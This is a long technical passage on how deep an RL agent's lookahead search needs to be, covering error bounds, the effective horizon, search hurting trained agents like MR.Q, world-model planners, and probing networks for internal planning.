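|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 16 |
| 5 | 66% | 96% | 1,024 |
| 10 | 39% | 91% | about 1 million |
| 50 | 0.6% | 61% | about 10³⁰ |

With b actions, an exhaustive search to depth h examines bʰ sequences. With four actions, searching seven steps deeper means examining about 16,000 times as many sequences, for the same guarantee as halving the value function's error. At γ = 0.99, that guarantee would take 69 more steps, which is infeasible for exhaustive search. Computation grows this fast only if the search treats every sequence separately. If a task has few enough situations to list in a table, the agent can reuse results, and computation grows only in proportion to depth.

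The formula gives an infinite bound at γ = 1, the setting MuZero uses for board games. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) covers tasks that last a fixed number of steps, T. The agent works out its value function backwards from the end, h steps at a time. If each update can add an error of up to e, the loss is at most 2Te/h. Doubling the lookahead depth h halves this bound, whether from one step to two or from 50 to 100.

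### What the worst case leaves out

The bound is almost useless for the robot at the junction. The robot's half-trained network estimates a value of 1 for the near half of the corridor, where the true value is 4.5, so e is 3.5. At depth 1 the bound on the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 3.5 / 0.1 = 63, even though the largest reward in the building is 5. The actual loss from wrongly turning left is 4.05 − 2 = 2.05. At depth 2 the bound falls by a tenth, to 56.7, while the actual loss falls to zero.

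The bound is so loose because it covers the case where every estimate is wrong in the most damaging direction at every decision. An error does harm only if it changes which action scores highest. If the best action leads every other by more than 2γʰe, an h-step search will always choose it. A smaller lead is enough for the robot, because the left turn ends the episode and its score contains no estimate. The robot will turn right as long as its estimate for the near half is above 2 / 0.9 = 2.22, which is less than half the true value.

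The error e is also the largest error anywhere, including in situations the agent never meets. Estimates are often better close to a reward, where there is less left to predict. The robot's network is wrong by 3.5 about the near half but only by 1 about the far half, so the second step of lookahead helped by letting the search use the better estimate. A deeper search can also end up using a worse estimate if it reaches situations that training seldom covered.

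The bound also ignores changes to the value function during training, and this omission works in the opposite direction. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports that if each round of training adds new errors of up to e, the worst case rises to 2γe/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, this is ten times the bound for a fixed value function. In practice, search during training usually improves the value function, which is how MuZero could learn well in most tasks from searches only a step or two deep.

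The bound also assumes a perfect model. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* adds a term for the errors of a learned model, which tends to grow as the search gets deeper. Looking further ahead therefore helps when the value function is less reliable than the model, which is likely early in training, when the agent has little data. Model error hurts even a one-step search. In *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the resulting loss grows with the difference between the highest and lowest values, because a wrong prediction does more harm when that difference is large.

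### Shortening the reward horizon instead

Discounting future rewards more heavily can also limit the harm from a poor model. Researchers call this a shorter planning horizon too, but it changes the discount factor γ, not the depth of the search. They often define the horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that an agent with a model estimated from limited data can do better if it plans with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate it.

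In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) split the loss from planning this way into two parts. The bias is what the agent loses by ignoring later rewards, even with a perfect model. The variance is what it loses because its model is wrong, and this part tends to zero as the agent collects more data. With little data, a lower discount factor may reduce the variance more than it increases the bias.

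Planning with a lower discount factor sometimes adds no bias. In any task with finitely many situations and actions, there is a threshold, called the Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy stops changing. For the robot, turning right is worth 5γ² and turning left is worth 2, so the threshold is the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63. A designer who wants the robot to value the future at γ = 0.99 could let it plan with γ = 0.7 and still get the best policy.

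Lefebvre and Durand's bound on the bias depends on how much values differ between situations and how much the agent's actions affect which situation comes next. If its actions don't affect what follows, the agent can ignore the future. For example, a film recommendation system can do this if today's recommendation has no effect on tomorrow's choices.

In partially observable tasks, the agent can't see everything about its situation. When several situations look the same, it can only work with averages over them, which makes the values and effects of its actions look more alike. Lefebvre and Durand concluded that shorter horizons might therefore be better in these tasks. Their argument requires that the policy still works well in the underlying situations, and the bound is loose, so it supports trying a lower discount factor but doesn't determine which one to use.

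### The effective horizon

A designer can learn little about real tasks from the bound in terms of e, because nobody knows e. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) instead asked how much lookahead a task requires when the value function is the average result of acting at random, which is about as uninformed as a value function can be.

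Their procedure, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), tries every sequence of k actions from the current situation. After each sequence it acts at random until the episode ends, repeats this m times, and averages the total rewards. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes about T²Aᵏm steps of experience. Since m equals A raised to the power log_A m, depth and repetition fit into a single exponent, and the smallest exponent that works is the effective horizon:

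H = min over k of [k + log_A m_k]

where m_k is the number of random playouts per sequence that GORP needs at depth k to have at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Suppose a game has four actions, and GORP needs 64 playouts at depth 1 but only 4 at depth 2. The first option gives 1 + log₄ 64 = 4 and the second gives 2 + log₄ 4 = 3, so if no other depth does better, the effective horizon is 3.

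An agent can therefore need fewer than ten steps of lookahead even when the effective horizon is 10. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, but one step of lookahead is enough. The rest of the effective horizon comes from the number of random playouts GORP needs to tell the actions apart, which is up to about 24,500 per action.

Distant rewards don't always raise the effective horizon either. If a task gives 1 point for every correct action, delaying all the points until the end of the episode leaves H unchanged, because the random playouts run to the end and count them anyway. But if only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, H is about as long as the whole episode, because random play almost never finds the reward.

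To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 tasks without randomness: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of Procgen games and 33 on MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps. They listed every situation in each task, tens of millions in some, so they could calculate the exact values of random play. They then trained PPO, a popular algorithm that learns without a model, for five million steps on each task.

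| Is one step of lookahead over random play optimal? | PPO finds the best policy | PPO does not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| No | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the tasks where one step of lookahead over random play was enough and in 29% of the others. Even in the 15 other tasks where it succeeded, a few steps of lookahead would have been enough.

The effective horizon also predicted how much experience PPO needed in the tasks it solved, with a rank correlation of 0.81. For DQN, another common algorithm, the correlation was 0.74. The best earlier measure had correlations of 0.69 for PPO and 0.58 for DQN. Predicting how much experience one algorithm needed from how much the other needed gave a correlation of 0.77, so the effective horizon was about as informative as running the other algorithm.

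The measure is less impressive at predicting only whether an algorithm will succeed or fail. It was right in 86% of cases for both PPO and DQN, but always predicting success would have been right in 61% for PPO and 75% for DQN, and two older measures reached 85% for DQN. The team also chose the cutoff that worked best on these same tasks.

The pattern seems to hold when the environment is random. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests BRIDGE tasks modified to have a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, one step of lookahead over random play earned at least 95% of the best possible return. The paper also introduces a version of GORP that uses neural networks to generalise between situations. This version solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and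 none of those on which both failed.

These results help explain why shallow lookahead often looks sufficient. The algorithms tend to succeed on tasks that need little lookahead and fail on those that need more. A survey of trained agents' successes will therefore mostly cover tasks that didn't need deep search, and a survey of all the tasks people care about could look quite different. BRIDGE leaves out long episodes because the team could not list all their situations. In seven full-length Atari games, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two and one of them in another three, which suggests that the pattern extends to some long tasks.

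### Three, five and ten steps in robot control

Direct tests of depth are rarer. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) ran a small one in *VIGOR*. Their agent is based on TD-MPC2 and learns to cope with visual distractions such as changed backgrounds. It normally plans three steps ahead, but they also tried five and ten steps on two tasks, spinning an object with a simulated finger and opening a door with a robot arm.

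The agents reached similar final scores at all three depths, but those that planned further ahead learned more slowly. Park and colleagues attribute this to prediction errors that compound over longer imagined sequences. That is plausible, but the setting for search depth also controls how many steps ahead the model learns to predict, so the experiment changes the model's training along with the search. Still, more than tripling the depth brought no lasting benefit on the two tasks tested. The team chose only two because longer horizons took much more computing time.

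### Chains in which no single step pays

*AquaMend* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the depth of lookahead is decisive. A robot that pours drinks must choose what to do when something it believes, such as which cup is least full, may no longer be true. It can measure again, undo the actions that depended on the belief, or carry on and accept the risk.

On the ordinary benchmarks, looking one step ahead was almost always enough. One-step and two-step planners had the same loss in all but one of 4,600 simulated episodes. On 4,000 small random problems, the one-step planner's expected loss was 0.4% higher than that of an exact planner, which works out the whole tree of possible measurements.

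Liu and colleagues then designed a test to make lookahead depth matter. The robot has several beliefs, exactly one of which has become false, and it can check each one separately. Undoing the affected action carries a penalty of about 2, while leaving the mistake uncorrected carries a penalty of 4. With four beliefs, each check carries a penalty of about 0.68. The first check has roughly a one in four chance of finding the mistake and saving 2, so its expected benefit is only 0.5. This is less than the penalty for the check, so a one-step planner doesn't check. But checking until the false belief is known takes 2.25 checks on average, for a penalty of about 1.52. Correcting the mistake brings the total to 3.52, which is still less than the penalty of 4 for leaving it uncorrected.

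The average losses follow this arithmetic closely:

| Beliefs | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.396 | 3.248 | 3.248 | 3.248 |
| 4 | 4.000 | 3.679 | 3.484 | 3.484 |
| 5 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 3.815 | 3.594 |
| 6 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 3.750 |

Two steps of lookahead are enough for three beliefs, but with four beliefs the two-step planner corrects the mistake only 60% of the time. With six beliefs, planners that look one, two or three steps ahead never start checking. The three-step planner also saves little time, taking about 45 milliseconds to decide compared with 54 for the exact planner.

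These planners have no learned value function. At the edge of the search, they assume that the robot will stop checking and take the best action given what it has found so far. An accurate value function would remove the need for depth. With four beliefs, if the first check finds nothing, three candidates remain and the expected cost from there is about 3.13. A one-step planner using that value would score the first check at 0.68 + ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 3.13 = 3.52, which is less than 4, so it would start checking. The test therefore measures how much depth is worth when the agent has no learned value for being halfway through the checks.

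Learning those intermediate values can itself require lookahead. In *Policy Gradient with Tree Search*, Koren, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained agents that update their policy only in the situations they visit. One task was a row of five positions, with a reward only for moving right at the last. An agent that started at the first position and always moved left was stuck there. It needed four extra steps of lookahead in training to escape, and using more than four brought no gain.

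Starting the agent in random positions also solved the problem, so wider experience can substitute for deeper lookahead, although learning was slow without the extra lookahead. In randomly generated tasks where the agent could reach any situation from any other and rewards were plentiful, extra lookahead made almost no difference. Koren and colleagues proved that each additional step can remove policies on which training gets stuck but never adds any, although they assumed an exact model, which a real agent rarely has.

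### Long imagined sequences in offline training

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. If its value function overestimates an action that the data don't cover, the agent can't try the action and correct the estimate. Most methods are therefore deliberately pessimistic, for instance penalising unfamiliar actions, and they keep imagined sequences short so that the model's errors don't build up.

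In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) removed the pessimism and found that short sequences then fail. Their agent, NEUBAY, uses a learned model to imagine following its policy and trains its value function on the result. The training target for H imagined steps has the same form as the lookahead score, so it multiplies the value estimate at the end by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, 95% of any overestimate in that final value remains in the target after five steps, compared with 13% after 200. Since each new estimate feeds into later targets, the errors from short sequences can keep growing.

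To keep long sequences usable, NEUBAY trains 100 models and ends a sequence when their predictions disagree too much. The most permissive limit the team tested was the highest disagreement found in the recorded data. The team also tested stricter limits, set at lower percentiles of that disagreement, which make the sequences shorter.

| Benchmark | Maximum | 99.9th percentile | 99th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
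| D4RL, walking and running | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| D4RL, robot hand | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| D4RL, mazes | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

At the most permissive setting, many sequences ran for hundreds of steps. At the strictest, scores on 16 datasets fell almost to zero, and the agents' value estimates were far above what the agents achieved. Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for long sequences, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to short ones, but tuning seems unlikely to explain a fall from 80.1 to 22.5.

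The result applies to agents without pessimism. The best pessimistic method scored 83.6 on the first benchmark, slightly more than NEUBAY, so long sequences are not the only remedy for overestimation. The result also applies only to training. NEUBAY's imagined sequences follow its policy and don't compare alternative plans. After training, the agent acts without imagining anything, even though it may have needed sequences of several hundred steps to learn good values.

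### When shallow lookahead is enough

For a single decision, a search of depth h is certain to be deep enough if the model is accurate and the best action leads the others by more than 2γʰe, where e is the value function's largest error in the situations where the search stops. The lead is likely to be large enough when the agent has trained on similar situations and its value function has learned to recognise partial progress. It also helps if rewards are frequent, because the agent quickly finds out which actions are better, or if mistakes are easy to undo, because the agent then loses little by being wrong.

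Shallow lookahead is not enough when each step of a good plan looks like a waste and the value function gives no credit for being partway through. The risk is greatest in long chains of steps that the agent has rarely or never completed. It is lower in Go, where a network can learn from millions of games what a promising position looks like.

An engineer could check whether deeper planning would help by adding a step or two of lookahead and measuring whether the agent improves. This check would have given the wrong answer in the test with six beliefs, where planners that looked one, two and three steps ahead all had a loss of exactly 4, but the exact planner reduced it to 3.75. Ruling out such a case requires comparing the agent with an exact solution, or with a search long enough to reach the end of the chain.

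## When search makes a trained agent choose worse

Adding search to a trained agent can lower its score, because a search that compares many options is very likely to run into large errors in the value function. The bound on the agent's loss tightens with every step of lookahead, but it also depends on the value function's largest error.

### How a search finds overestimates

Suppose an agent has ten equally good actions, and its estimate of each action's value has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, which is about 1.5 points too high on average. With 100 actions it is about 2.5 points too high, and with 1,000 about 3.2. This is called overestimation, the tendency to pick actions whose values were estimated too high when choosing the highest estimate.

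Overestimation does harm when bad options have unreliable estimates, but not when the actions really are equally good. Unreliable estimates for bad options are common because training mostly corrects the estimates for actions the agent often takes. Suppose the delivery robot's building also has ten storerooms, all worth nothing, which the robot has hardly ever entered. Its network correctly estimates that the office is worth 4.05 from the junction, but its estimate for each storeroom could be anything from −6 to 6. Each storeroom has a 16% chance of looking better than the office, so the chance that at least one does is 83%. A robot that compares every room will therefore probably end up in a storeroom, while one that follows a good policy goes to the office without using those estimates. MuZero's performance collapsed under breadth-first search for much the same reason.

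*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes a related problem that researchers noticed in the 1980s, when they built artificial games in which searching deeper led to worse moves. According to a later analysis, this happens most when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and the evaluation function gives only a few distinct scores. The problem is uncommon in real games but occurs in some parts of chess.

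### A chain of ten steps

Search can also fail without any errors in the estimates. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent at the start of a chain. One action moves it a step forward, and every other action sends it to a dead end that it can never leave. The only reward is at the end of the chain. The agent has a perfect model and an exact value function. It samples m random sequences of n actions, scores each one, and follows the best. With A actions to choose from, the probability that at least one sampled sequence stays on the chain is

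1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With ten actions and 1,000 samples, the chance of sampling the right sequence is about 0.63 for sequences of three steps. For sequences of ten steps it is about one in ten million, because only one of the ten billion possible sequences is right. An agent that looked one step ahead would almost certainly choose correctly, since its value function already distinguishes the chain from the dead end. The longer search loses this advantage because it applies the value function only at the end of each sequence.

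The problem in this example mainly affects blind sampling. MCTS evaluates each situation as it adds it to the tree, so with exact values it would find the right first step quickly. Sampling from a trained policy also helps a lot. If the policy gives the right action a probability of 50% at every step, 1,000 samples have a 62% chance of including a correct ten-step sequence. At 90%, about a third of samples are correct. Practical agents such as TD-MPC2 therefore take some of their candidate sequences from the policy, and look only three steps ahead.

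### The same search in two agents

Chang and colleagues then tested search in two agents with similar networks and training objectives. TD-MPC2 normally chooses actions by searching with its learned model. MR.Q also learns a model, but only because predicting what happens next helps its network learn useful features, and its policy network chooses every action. The team removed the search from TD-MPC2 and added the same search to MR.Q. This search samples three-step action sequences, scores them with the usual lookahead formula, and then samples again around the best ones several times.

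TD-MPC2 and MR.Q were tested with and without search on 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and five from Gym, another collection of tasks in which simulated bodies run, hop and walk. TD-MPC2 did better with search in 11 of the 12 Control Suite tasks but worse in four of the five Gym tasks. MR.Q did worse with search in 16 of the 17 tasks. In the task of making a humanoid stand, where scores go up to about 1,000, search raised TD-MPC2's score by 234 points and lowered MR.Q's by 757.

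A worse model can't explain this, because MR.Q's model predicted the next three steps more accurately than TD-MPC2's in 13 of the 17 tasks. In the humanoid task, MR.Q's predicted returns were also about ten times closer to the true returns.

In this experiment, search chose the agents' actions both during and after training. It therefore affected the experience from which MR.Q learned its values, as well as the trained agent's choices. Chang and colleagues trace MR.Q's losses to the changed experience.

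### Values for actions nobody tries

Both agents train their value functions toward the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in situation s, s′ is the next situation, and π(s′) is the action the policy network would take there. When the policy network also controls the agent, mistakes tend to correct themselves. If the network overrates an action, the agent tries it, gets less reward than expected, and lowers the estimate.

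When search controls the agent, it may never try the action the target assumes. Suppose the robot's policy network would enter a storeroom because it wrongly values the room at 6. A search that simulates going in predicts no reward there and sends the robot to the office instead, so the robot never learns that the storeroom is empty. The value of 6 then feeds into the targets for every situation that leads to the junction. Because the search uses these inflated values at the end of its simulated sequences, it can eventually choose worse actions too.

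One solution would be to compute the targets with search too, but a typical training update uses 256 stored situations and would need a search for each one. MuZero uses a similar amount of computation to train on the results of its own searches, so it largely avoids the mismatch. This may be one reason search while acting seldom hurt its performance.

Chang and colleagues compared the agents' value estimates with the returns they then earned. With search, MR.Q overestimated its returns in almost every task. The overestimate was smallest in the Gym task Ant, the only task where search had helped. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its overestimates were large in the five tasks where search had hurt it. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a failing agent could also overestimate its returns for other reasons.

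Value functions can also underestimate returns. *Dream-MPC* reports an experiment that trained TD-MPC2 without search to make a dog run. When a much better policy controlled the dog, TD-MPC2's value function badly underestimated the returns and gave nearly the same estimate for every run. Training with search partly corrected this, apparently because the search led the agent to try better actions. So search during training can supply experience that a value function needs, but it can also create the mismatch that inflates the function's estimates.

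### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Chang and colleagues' remedy is to train ten value functions and use the lowest of their estimates, both in the training targets and at the end of each imagined sequence. The ten estimates tend to be close together for familiar actions and far apart for unfamiliar ones. For example, the estimates for a familiar action worth 4 might range from 3.8 to 4.2, while those for an unfamiliar action worth 2 might range from 1 to 9 and average 5. A search that used the averages would pick the unfamiliar action, but one that used the lowest estimates would compare 3.8 with 1 and pick the familiar one. The drawback is that good unfamiliar actions will look bad too.

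The team called the resulting agent MRS.Q and tested it on over 50 tasks, including tasks from the Control Suite, Gym and HumanoidBench, which simulates a humanoid robot with or without hands. The next table gives average scores after a million training steps. Gym scores are relative to TD3, an older algorithm whose score is set to 1, and the other scores are in thousands of points. The imitating agent, from Wang and colleagues' study, trains its network to copy the planner.

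| Agent | Searches | Gym | Control Suite | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Imitating agent | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The repair more than doubles the Gym score of MR.Q with search. On the humanoid with hands, MRS.Q scores nearly twice as much as MR.Q without search. But MRS.Q does slightly worse than MR.Q in the Control Suite, and its lead in Gym is within the margin of error. It also takes much more computation to run.

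MRS.Q needs all ten of its value functions. With only two, its score falls by 0.63 in Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, which would leave it below MR.Q without search on both. Using the average of the value functions instead of the minimum during search, while keeping the minimum in the targets, lowers the same scores by 0.33 and 0.19. Making the same change to TD-MPC2 helped much less, adding 0.11 on the humanoid with hands and 0.07 or less elsewhere. MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in a few smaller settings, so running MR.Q with ten value functions and no search would test more cleanly what search adds.

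Chang and colleagues argue that imitating the planner is a poor remedy because the planner's choices change too quickly during training to be a stable target. Their table only partly supports this, because the imitating agent does badly in Gym but has the best score in the Control Suite, where Wang and colleagues developed it.

These results weaken the claim that search adds little to a trained agent. An engineer who added ordinary search to MR.Q would have wrongly concluded that search was useless on the humanoid tasks without hands and harmful in Gym, when part of the shortfall came from a fault in how the agent learned its values. The claim still holds in the Control Suite, the source of three of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, because search brought no gain there even after that fault was fixed. MRS.Q looks only three steps ahead, so its success on the humanoid is evidence for shallow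 search.

### Models that can't judge unfamiliar policies

MuZero's learned model is also least reliable for unfamiliar behaviour. *What model does MuZero learn?* compares the model's predicted rewards with the real ones for every possible sequence of a few actions, in three simple environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. The error is larger for sequences that are less likely under MuZero's policy.

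This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because a better policy is by definition different from the current one. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors when predicting the returns of the same agent's later, better policies. An agent with such a model could search for a long time without recognising a good plan. Without the policy network or the value function to guide it, the search worked to some extent in the pole task but failed completely in the other two tasks.

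The policy network's guidance therefore not only saves time but also helps by keeping the search among action sequences that the model predicts well. It also keeps the search close to what the agent already does. The paper suggests that MuZero's model may help mainly by letting the network represent policies and values more richly, which is consistent with Muesli's success on Atari without deep search.

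*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's loss depends on the largest gap between the predicted and true costs of the plans it considers, which makes average accuracy a poor guide. Considering more plans can widen this gap but never narrow it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, when the set of possible policies is large, an imperfect model will almost always rank some pair of them in the wrong order. The proof doesn't show that an agent will find such a pair, or that the mistake will be serious. The paper also derives a "safe horizon" within which the damage stays below a chosen limit.

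### Longer searches, worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) observed a search going wrong as it ran. They studied models that predict compressed descriptions of future images, paired with a planner that looks for actions leading to a goal image. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around them, and repeats this 30 times. To follow the search, they carried out the planner's current plan after every round.

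One task was to move through a door between two rooms. The success rate reached 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model's predicted cost, where lower is better, kept falling. The planner's final plans failed on 64 of the 122 problems it had solved at some point. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems solved at some point. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%.

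To fix this, the team trained a small network to estimate which actions would lead from each predicted state to the next. A plan receives a penalty if its actions don't match these estimates. This raised the final success rate in the two-room task from 39% to 76%. Part of the problem in that task was faulty training data, in which the recorded positions didn't match the images. A model retrained on corrected data reached 82%.

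Each of these tests carried out a single plan from start to finish, which makes the problem look worse than it would in normal use, where agents usually replan as they go. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that in 600 navigation episodes with two such models, the standard planner had failed 179 after its first plan but only 33 after its third.

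Yin and colleagues also found a flaw in how the planner searched. The models take actions in blocks of five, and the planner chose each of the five independently, so movements in different directions tended to cancel out. As a result, the planner rarely tried steady movement in one direction, which was common in the training data. When the team made it choose one action per block and repeat it five times, failures in 1,188 episodes across three models fell from 135 to 61. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable with the same models and the same amount of computation. Poor planning results may be due more to the search than to the model or the task.

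### Choosing among a robot's own suggestions

*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how well an agent recognises a good option. It studies a world action model, a network that suggests actions for a robot and generates an image of the expected result. The network can plan by suggesting several actions and choosing the one whose predicted result looks best.

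The team took 64 moments from four tasks in a simulated kitchen and used the model to generate 16 sequences of 32 actions each for every moment. They then restored the simulator to the same moment 16 times, carried out a different sequence each time, and let the robot continue as usual.

| How the robot chooses | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 50.2% |
| By the model's learned value | 51.6% |
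| By perfect knowledge of the outcomes | 59.4% |

Perfect selection would have succeeded at 38 of the 64 moments. Selecting by the learned value succeeded at 33, about one more than random choice, and that advantage nearly disappeared when the team broke ties at random. Two other methods, one based on image similarity and one using a vision-language model to judge progress, did no better than random choice.

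At 51 of the 64 moments, the choice made no difference because all 16 suggestions succeeded or all of them failed. The same was true of 42 of the 48 moments in an earlier test, which were taken from the start of tasks. In that earlier test, perfect selection would have raised success from 68.9% to 79.2%, but selecting by the learned value lowered it to 66.7%. Using a more varied set of suggestions did not make a successful one available more often.

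Here search has little to gain at most decisions and identifies the exceptions poorly. The numbers are small and come from one model, and perfect selection at every step could add more than it did at a single step. But in a test of the whole process on 24 tasks, choosing among four suggestions by learned value at every decision gave a success rate of 66.8%, only slightly above the 65.9% from taking a single suggestion.

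### When the maze has changed

Hamrick and colleagues' agents gained little from search in new mazes, where planning should be most useful. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025) examines why this kind of search performs so poorly in changed environments and presents a way to improve it.

Researchers trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8×8 grid with two walls, each with a gap at one end. In the hardest test, they moved both gaps to the opposite ends, which made the old route useless. The agents had a perfect model of the new maze but kept their old policy and value networks. Standard AlphaZero did poorly even with a large planning budget. Ignoring the policy network helped in some of the easier tests, but not enough in this one.

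The problem is that the search corrects a wrong value slowly. The value network still gives a high estimate to the place where the gap used to be. When the agent walks into the wall there, it stays in place and receives no penalty, so each simulated bump lowers the estimate only through discounting. With γ = 0.95, halving the estimate takes about 14 bumps in a row. The search can use its whole budget on these bumps without looking for the new gap.

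Tamassia and Böhmer made three changes to the search. It always follows the highest current estimate, which produces a deeper tree. It keeps the useful part of the tree from one move to the next. It also cuts off any branch that returns to a situation already on the same path, so the agent can't keep bumping into a wall. With all three changes, the agent acted almost optimally in every maze, even on a small search budget. Without the rule against loops, its score in the hardest test fell close to zero at every budget tested.

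So search can overcome outdated habits if it has a correct model and a way to reject false estimates quickly. This result comes from tiny mazes with no randomness, where repeated situations are easy to recognise. A robot would need a looser test for loops, because its camera hardly ever produces exactly the same image twice.

An agent's learned model may also be wrong about the new situation. In *GOALPOST*, Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that pushes objects of different shapes to a target, including shapes missing from its training. Searching for longer raised its success rate from 23% to 41%, but searching beyond 30 rounds didn't improve it further.

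Learning during the task helped more. After each part of a plan, the model took a small training step to reduce its latest prediction errors. On four shapes, two of them new, this raised success from 34.1% to 59.6% with the same amount of search. Shifting all the predictions by the same amount produced 94% of the gain, and has the same effect as moving the target to compensate for a consistent error in aim. The model barely improved at predicting how the outcomes of different actions would differ. With the correction, three rounds of search worked better than 30 without it.

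### Learning when to plan

If search helps in some situations and not in others, an agent could learn when to use it. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do this in games where time passes while the agent plans. Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake keep moving during planning, and in timed versions of Hex and Go, planning uses up the agent's clock.

The team trained an AlphaZero-style planner for each game, froze it, and added a small network, the gate, that sets the planning time based on the situation. In the three moving games, the gate can choose one to four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. The policy network controls the agent until the plan is ready. The gate learns from the game's rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning, and running it takes almost no time compared with a search.

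| Game | Best fixed planning time or hand-made rule | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex, expected score | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go, expected score | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the moving games, every choice uses the same average amount of computation per frame, so the improvement comes from better timing. In Tetris, the gate chooses short plans when the board is almost empty and any sensible move will do, and mostly longer ones as the board fills up. In Snake, it plans for longer when the snake is running out of room. In Pac-Man, where even a good move is useless if it comes too late, it reacts quickly when a ghost is close and plans longest when the ghosts are far away.

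The planner in these games had a perfect simulator, so the gate mainly had to balance better moves against lost time. With a learned model, it would also have to detect when a search was about to make the agent choose worse. Tian and colleagues looked for signs of failing plans in their models' predictions and scored each sign on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The best sign reached only 0.56 in the two-room task and 0.63 in a cube-moving task, because the search had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked good.

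## Whether networks with no search procedure learn to plan internally

Hamrick and colleagues' trained network solved 85% of its Sokoban puzzles after they switched off its tree search (MCTS). This removed only the search that engineers wrote. The network's own layers could still be working out future moves before they produce an action, which would be planning in Carlsmith's loose sense. Researchers have looked for such planning most closely in two networks, one that plays Sokoban and one that plays chess. Both represent future moves and use them, but neither does anything much like MCTS.

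### What would count as evidence

Good play alone can't show whether a network plans, but Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) still preferred to judge planning by its effects. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, they asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. They proposed instead that a planning agent should cope with new situations, learn from little data, and perform better when given more time to compute. Improvement with time is the strongest evidence of the three, since there is no obvious reason why a fixed set of reactions should benefit from it.

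Later researchers looked inside the network with probes. A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict something, such as the agent's later moves, from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs). If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, unless the probe itself computed it. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with a probe of an untrained network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also has the probe predict the whole plan at once, because a probe that sees its own earlier predictions can use them to construct the rest. With four possible actions, a random guess gets the first five actions of a plan right about once in a thousand attempts.

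Even an accurate probe does not show that the network plans. Suppose the delivery robot always turns right at the junction and then goes to the office. Any activation that encodes "right" also predicts "office", although the network may have computed nothing about the office. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about language models, whose activations may contain readable information about the future simply because it is useful for the current prediction.

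Researchers therefore also change the activations to see how the agent's behavior changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two slightly different situations and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. For example, the robot's office might be open in one run and locked in the other. If copying the office activations from the locked run into the open run makes the robot turn left at the junction, its choice there depended on what the network had stored about the office.

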